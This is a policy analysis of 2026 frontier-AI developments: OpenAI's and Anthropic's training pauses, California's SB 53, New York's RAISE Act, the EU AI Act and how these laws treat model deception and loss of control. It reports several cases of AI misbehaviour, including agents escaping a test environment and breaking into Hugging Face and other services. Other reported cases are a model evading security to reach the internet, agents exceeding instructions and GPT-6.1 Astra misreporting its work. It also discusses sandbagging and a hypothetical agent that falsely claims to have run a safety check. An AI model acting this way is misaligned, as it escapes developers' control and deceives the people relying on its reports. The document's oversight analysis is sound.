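OpenAI had already slowed some of its work by then. In July 2026, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run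 code, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August, while smaller training runs and product work continued.

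OpenAI separately slowed work on Astra, a then-unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and by 18 August a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting to move to secure systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI said the model had crossed the Critical threshold and began to release it, at first only to businesses.

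OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a developer acting on a written pause commitment, but the company read that commitment rather loosely. Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra while it was still defining the new security requirements. OpenAI could reply that in August it had only failed to rule out the danger, or that the work it allowed already met the standard. Outsiders can't check either answer, because OpenAI wrote the standard and decided which jobs met it.

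OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its most advanced models. It gave no date for resuming, saying it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites.

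About a week later, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but worse than the previous version in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI abandoned the release and turned to later models.

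OpenAI therefore stopped a launch partly because the model deceived users, although its framework, at least in version 2, had no capability threshold for deception. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision looks right, but nobody outside the company knows what the bar is. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

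OpenAI used the same kind of discretion on a smaller scale with a model that can work for long periods without supervision. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company says it paused internal access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. It then built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. A threshold written in advance would probably not have caught these failures, since the company didn't know what to test for.

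### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic took longer to act. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, it had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. Within nine hours, three other leaders had endorsed it: Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The endorsements did not stop any development by themselves, and they came with no dates, thresholds or agreed meaning of "slow". Hassabis said the details still needed working through.

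On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said the delay was mainly to give the company time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. In February, Anthropic had treated the hardest part of weight security as a problem for the whole industry. By November, it evidently thought at least some improvement justified a unilateral delay.

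The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hadn't begun to pretrain. Several reports described it as a pause in releasing a model, which was a separate decision. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei saying the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei gave no length for either the release pause or the staff limits.

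The delay is also only partial. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". The company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable, but Amodei recommends that lawmakers require a much longer wait.

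Even so, a six-week delay matters more than its length suggests. Amodei notes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now forgoes roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

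The table sets out the main stoppages by the rule that each company was following.

| What stopped | How long | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | None cited |
| OpenAI's Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Until each job met them; release began after 27 days | "Critical" threshold in its framework |
| Training of OpenAI's most advanced models, September | No end date given | Its own confidence in new safeguards |
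| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned | An unpublished internal standard |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard Anthropic had just set itself |

No law directly ordered any of these slowdowns. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans for Astra. But the Astra slowdown wasn't wholly voluntary, because California's SB 53 had by then given OpenAI a legal duty to comply with its own published framework, including the clause about Critical models. The threat was modest, since the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Forlini OpenAI had probably spent on computing power just to investigate the July break-in. Anthropic had no such legal duty because it had withdrawn its equivalent promise.

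### Why did they stop?

Security concerns best explain what OpenAI did in July and August. Its agents had attacked other companies, it hadn't noticed them organising to do so, and it was about to train more capable ones. A company that cared only about its own interests would have had good reason to stop and fix this. It would also have had reason to fear liability, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a criminal investigation. OpenAI doesn't cite liability in its account, but good lawyers would probably have advised it not to.

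The shortage of computing power is harder to assess. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers in September because Astra was so heavily used. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the same chips for products. This might have made the late September pause easier, but it can't explain the August one, which began before Astra was on sale. OpenAI's new safeguards also use more computing power, and monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

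A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start in November. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a deception as egregious as a fake pause. That is some protection, and the METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic may provide more.

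Staff had been pressing for a slowdown for months. After the July break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the leading developers of recklessness. OpenAI researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Frontier developers depend on a small number of people who can easily find work elsewhere, so a threat to leave may influence these developers more than a small fine would.

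Political pressure was growing too. In June, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first request of its kind. The September endorsements came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules it hadn't shaped. Anthropic's delay ends at about the time a new Congress takes office. Amodei was also asking that Congress for legislation, which is easier to do when his own company already follows a similar rule.

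Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because other news could have raised the price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes unconfirmed rumours, spread over the preceding weekend, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

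Some of what Anthropic did is hard to explain without conscience, though conscience can't be observed. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people could have been making the company more competitive. On the question of what companies fund, these moves may matter more than the six-week delay, because they change who does the safety work after it ends. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep them there, and no law requires it to.

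My best guess is that security explains most of OpenAI's summer pauses, and that product quality contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. Anthropic's delay probably had more to do with conviction, staff pressure and the prospect of legislation. But these motives tend to occur together, because a frightening incident can alarm staff, attract politicians' attention and raise the legal risk all at once.

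### How much the written promise mattered

Anthropic's delay shows that a company may pause without having promised to, so one that drops its pause commitment may still pause. But OpenAI's written promise was useful because it named a threshold, which led to a public announcement on a particular date and let outsiders ask whether the company was doing what it had said. If Anthropic had begun pretraining in November as planned, it would have broken no promise, and the public would never have known there was a decision to make.

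Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop for as long as it took, and none of these cases tests that promise. The halts whose length is known lasted weeks, while the leading companies are often months apart. OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models when it came out, so OpenAI evidently stayed at the front despite the August slowdown. Companies have shown that they will accept a delay they can probably recover from, especially after an alarming incident. Nobody yet knows whether a company would keep an unenforceable promise if that meant falling a year behind.

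The next evidence should come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", so the company could start on time even if an outside evaluator were not satisfied.

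## What do the new laws require, and do companies promise less because of them?

The laws that bind frontier developers mostly require them to disclose information and to follow safety frameworks that they wrote themselves. When Anthropic decides in January whether its security is good enough to start training, for example, it will largely apply its own standard. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks could lead them to promise less, because that makes it easier to comply. So far, the laws seem to have affected how companies word some promises and which document they put them in, but there is little sign that companies promise less overall.

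### What each law requires

Three laws deal directly with catastrophic risk from frontier models. New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
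| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

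SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. But the Act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. A developer could cover outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them. Lawmakers loosened an earlier draft by dropping a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

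A large developer also has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after people could use the model, and justified the delay by calling the release "experimental". That excuse would be harder to use now, because the Act applies whenever a developer makes a model available for others to use, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model.

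Large developers must give the state some information that the public has no right to see. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

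The Act also protects staff whose job is to manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report internally. These employees can sue. If they show that their disclosure contributed to how the company treated them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. These protections may be among the Act's more useful provisions, because employees are often the only people who could know that a company had ignored its framework.

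Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause allows fines only against large developers.

The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the final one. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the ban and otherwise follows SB 53 closely. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

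The remaining differences from California mostly make New York stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can also write further rules, a broad power that California didn't give its own agency. The office's funding and the power to make rules could matter more than the size of the fine.

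Two bills from State Senator Andrew Gounardes would go further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in May, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The other bill, which has a similar title, covers outside verifiers that a developer would hire to check whether the developer follows its own framework.

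The EU's AI Act regulates the model more directly. Under Article 55, a developer of a model with "systemic risk" must test it, assess and mitigate the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. The Commission can fine developers that don't under Article 101. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

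The Act doesn't define adequate mitigation, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to write a framework and to give the AI Office a report on each model before release. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which is fairly close to a pause commitment. As Zhu describes, they must reassess the framework at least every twelve months and send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why it changed. Outsiders see less of this than in California,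 since the Code only requires companies to publish summaries, and only where this helps assess or reduce the risks.

### Which duties require a company to act?

The table sorts the main duties by whether a company can meet them through disclosure alone.

| Duty | Kind | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and justify material changes to it | Transparency | California, New York |
| Publish a report on each new model | Transparency | California, New York |
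| Give the regulator a framework and model reports | Transparency | EU, for signatories of the Code |
| Report serious incidents | Transparency | All three |
| Report on risks from internal use | Transparency | California, New York |
| Follow the company's own framework | Between the two | California, New York |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Substantive, but limited to statements | California, New York |
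| Protect whistleblowers | Substantive | California, EU |
| Test models and mitigate systemic risks | Substantive | EU |
| Keep models adequately secure | Substantive | EU |

Only the EU requires developers to make their models safer regardless of what they have promised. But each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, until the AI Office objects. Such an open-ended duty encourages the kind of symbolic compliance that employers practised under civil rights law, although the AI Office has the advantage of seeing a company's reasoning before a release.

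Legislators may be right to leave the details open. In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53 for doing this because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, mostly agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules but doesn't think the companies should either. American accounting offers a third option. A specialist nonprofit writes the standards under a federal agency's oversight, so companies don't write the rules that their own auditors apply. The comparison is helpful but slightly generous to AI, because accountants have had centuries to agree on basic concepts such as debt.

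### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Congress can override a state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. The president can't override state laws alone, but can ask agencies to challenge them in court. President Trump did so in December 2025, in an executive order against state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws on AI development. Gallagher notes that it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

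A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered more in return for suspending state laws. The suspension would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and frontier developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Someone worried about catastrophic risk might reasonably have accepted this, since neither California nor New York requires an audit. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and one safety group said it did too little about advanced AI.

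No federal statute had overridden either state law by early December 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked in November, still listed New York's Act as taking effect on 1 January. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes it unlikely that Congress will override the state laws without imposing federal duties on companies. The change may also make companies more willing to accept such duties in exchange for an override.

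### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with companies over regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the accord. The six companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and review by a board committee.

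The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company has to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models don't access other systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did in July. The promise about boards is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January.

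These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has achieved anything. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies also write the internal standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company met a standard that was too low. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do it.

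The accord remains voluntary. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company could also make the audits legally binding on itself, perhaps without meaning to. If its SB 53 framework said it would carry out the audits, California could fine it for not doing so. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise describing them somewhere else.

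### Amodei's proposal for binding rules

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require all frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept independent evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block training it judged too dangerous. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

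The last two rules would create a kind of substantive duty that no American law yet imposes. They would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since American rivals would have to wait too. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the plan as a federal floor rather than a ceiling, so states could presumably add stricter rules.

How much the power to block would matter depends on when the government could use it. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion in damage*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, and that definition determines what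 a company has to write about. Under a federal law of this kind, officials might have to show that a model posed such a danger before anyone had used it, which would be hard without a lot of access and expertise.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The worry has some basis, because Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators and waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, so some of the rules would require fewer changes from it than from its rivals. But that would be true of almost any good safety rule proposed by a company that already followed it. The objection is stronger against particular details, such as the thresholds, than against the idea of binding rules.

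### Why a binding framework could lead to weaker promises

Suppose a developer considers adding this sentence to its framework: "We will give outside evaluators at least four weeks with every new model." Before 2026, a company that made this promise and gave evaluators only three weeks risked some embarrassment, but under SB 53 it risks a lawsuit. If the developer instead writes "We aim to give outside evaluators sufficient time", a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach, and if it leaves the sentence out, it has no promise to break. The law therefore gives companies the most reason to avoid precise promises, which are also the ones outsiders can check.

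The company can also delete the sentence later. It has to publish a justification, but the justification doesn't have to be good, so "We changed this to preserve flexibility" would probably be enough.

The fine alone gives companies little reason to promise less. If a company has a 10% chance of breaking a promise in a given year, and the state would discover this and win one time in five, the expected fine is at most $20,000, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A lawsuit would do more damage than the fine, since it could expose internal documents, alarm customers and, at a listed company such as Anthropic, encourage shareholders to sue. Lawyers also tend to remove a promise that creates even a small avoidable risk, especially if nobody argues for keeping it.

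The EU's fines are larger, and a 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But a company that deletes a promise must still mitigate systemic risk, and might find it harder to show that it has done so. Companies therefore have less reason to promise little under a substantive duty like this one, even when the penalty for breaking it is much higher.

The laws also create pressure to promise more. A developer whose framework omits model theft or internal use now has to write something about both. Together, these pressures should make detailed frameworks looser and thin ones fuller.

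### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic had the most detailed framework, so it faced the most risk from a law that made frameworks binding. On 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

Gallagher describes this as a "dual-track system" in which the voluntary policy contains the detailed commitments, while the legally binding document is "vague and discretionary" and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to follow. The Midas Project could be expected to make this criticism, but it also closely matches what the incentive would lead a company to do.

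The compliance framework isn't thinner in every respect. It commits Anthropic to publish a changelog as well as the justification that California requires, and Anthropic moved some of its promises about security reviews into it, where the state may be able to enforce them. Having two documents also lets a company publish ambitious goals without risking a lawsuit for falling short. With only one, it might delete any goal it wasn't sure of reaching. AI Lab Watch had recommended keeping plans and commitments separate for much the same reason.

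The order of Anthropic's edits suggests that its voluntary policy shapes the compliance framework, which California can enforce. The company published version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, and on 2 March it revised the framework's risk tiers in all four categories. In June and July, it changed the framework again to match later versions of the policy. These updates usually came within weeks of the policy changes, and the law has done little to prevent them.

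The timing is also evidence against the idea that SB 53 led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic removed the commitment from its voluntary policy two months after creating a separate document for legal purposes. If that arrangement worked as intended, the commitment no longer carried much legal risk. Competition explains the change better. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told Time that rivals were "blazing ahead", and Holden Karnofsky, who described an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't reached a threshold.

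The arrangement may not work as intended. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Even if a court disagreed, the Act forbids materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could probably miss a goal without breaking that rule, but it couldn't safely claim to follow a voluntary policy it was ignoring.

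### Did other companies promise less?

Zhu's counts allow a rough test across companies. Companies completed six of the study's twelve revisions before SB 53 took effect and six afterwards. The totals below are sums of the figures for each revision.

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments | 274 | 262 |
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 113 (41%) | 117 (45%) |
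| Strengthened | 32 (12%) | 45 (17%) |
| Added | 52 | 121 |

Companies weakened existing commitments at about the same rate in both periods, but they added more than twice as many new ones in 2026. Meta accounts for 57 of the 121 added that year, but the other five revisions still added more than the six earlier ones combined. This pattern fits better with companies filling in subjects that the law requires them to cover than with a general retreat from making promises. However, the companies differ between the two periods, and an added promise may be much weaker than a deleted one.

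The evidence fits fairly well with the prediction that frameworks would become more alike. Anthropic, which had promised the most, weakened 56 of its 69 existing commitments in version 3.0 of its framework. Meta weakened only 11 of 49 and added dozens of new ones. But Anthropic may have promised too much in 2023, in which case it would have loosened its framework even without a new law.

The clearest sign that the law has influenced a company's commitments comes from Microsoft. In February 2026, it halved the frequency of its framework reviews to once every twelve months, citing its "regulatory obligations". That is the minimum that California and the EU Code both require. The change is small, but it shows how a legal minimum can become the norm, even for a company that used to do more.

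xAI's old 50% limit on dishonesty is a more troubling example. One week after xAI adopted the limit in August 2025, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. No law then required the company to follow its framework, so the dispute ended there.

xAI kept the limit in the version it published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. For the next six months, the limit was probably enforceable. When xAI replaced it in June 2026, it used a phrase from the EU's Code, "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The new wording may well satisfy European regulators, but it gives a Californian prosecutor much less to work with. xAI hasn't explained the change, so nobody outside the company can say whether the risk of a lawsuit was the reason.

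That silence may itself breach SB 53, which requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Zhu found no published explanation of the June revision. xAI could have published one that Zhu missed, or could argue that the change wasn't material, a term the Act doesn't define. No authority has accused the company of a breach.

### What have regulators enforced?

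By early December 2026, there were no publicly known cases of California penalising a developer under SB 53 or of the AI Office fining one under the AI Act. The AI Office had been able to issue fines for only four months. California receives incident reports in confidence, and its first annual summaries of them are due from 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymised, so they may show how many incidents developers reported without revealing who reported them.

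Most of the public allegations come from The Midas Project. The most important one is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend, and that OpenAI released the model without adequate ones. If that is right, OpenAI violated SB 53, which requires it to follow its own framework.

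OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating. Gallagher points out that, on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

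No authority has ruled on the accusation against OpenAI, and the main account of it here comes from the accuser. OpenAI's reading might be sincere, since companies often write rules without anticipating every case. But under SB 53, good faith is an excuse only for misleading statements, not for failing to follow a framework, so a sincere mistake might still be a violation, though with a smaller penalty. If a court accepted that unclear wording protects a developer, every developer would have another reason to write unclearly.

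The Midas Project has made a similar complaint about Google. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google replied that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later said it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, and The Midas Project suspects that users had already had that model for seven days. SB 53 requires a report on a "substantially modified" model, but each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed that much.

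The federal government has investigated AI companies under a much older law. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

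A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found wrongdoing. The allegations in the lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI that month are also unproven. But FTC investigations often end in settlements that companies must follow for up to 20 years. Such a settlement could bind Anthropic or OpenAI more tightly than SB 53 does, because the company couldn't rewrite it on its own.

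## Are deception and loss of control written into law, and can they be measured?

California, New York and the EU all name deception by models and loss of control in their rules for frontier developers. But neither has an accepted test, and a company that gets a bad result usually only has to report it or follow a procedure the company wrote itself. Deception is easier to measure, but loss of control carries the stronger legal duty, at least in the EU.

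### Deception in the law

SB 53 treats some deception by models as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state. To qualify, a case must meet all four parts of the definition in AGORA's copy of the Act.

| The Act's wording | What an enforcer would have to prove |
|---|---|
| A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | The model misled the company that made it, not just a user, and did more than make a mistake |
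| "to subvert the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" | The deception served to get past a safeguard |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | It happened in real work, or in a test of something else |
| "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | It showed that a disaster on the Act's scale had become appreciably more likely |

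The first two parts would probably cause a lot of argument. The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and the word "to" suggests that the deception must have a purpose. Suppose a coding agent skips a safety check but reports that it ran one. The agent has misled its developer, but it may only have been taking a shortcut. To show that the agent was subverting the company's monitoring, a prosecutor would need its logs and written reasoning, which the company holds.

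The exception for evaluations is sensible, because a company that had to report every deception it provoked in a test would have a reason to test less. But it also means the state may never learn of the best-documented cases.

The last part depends on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Deception isn't one of the three, so it counts only as a sign that one of them has become more likely. The Act doesn't define how likely a risk must be to count as "material". If a model's deception raised the chance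 of a billion-dollar cyberattack tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the developer could still argue that the risk was too small to count.

New York's law contains the same clause, as DWT notes, but its reporting period may start sooner. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours can start once the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This matters for deception because a company could suspect, without being sure, for weeks that a model had misled it.

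The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines deception more broadly, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". It includes sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately does badly on it. A regulator using this definition wouldn't have to prove what the model was trying to do, or that anyone was in danger, but one false statement wouldn't be enough because the behaviour must be systematic.

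The Code treats deception as a possible cause of other risks and as a threat to the reliability of tests. Companies that sign the safety chapter have to use state-of-the-art methods to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". The AI Office could therefore object to a test that a deceptive model would easily pass, but it can't enforce a maximum rate of deception because the Code doesn't set one.

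### How developers measure deception

Few companies have set such a limit for themselves either. xAI had a limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test but dropped it in June 2026. OpenAI's approach shows why such limits are rare. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company prioritizes dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A danger must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its "research categories", which it studies without setting firm thresholds.

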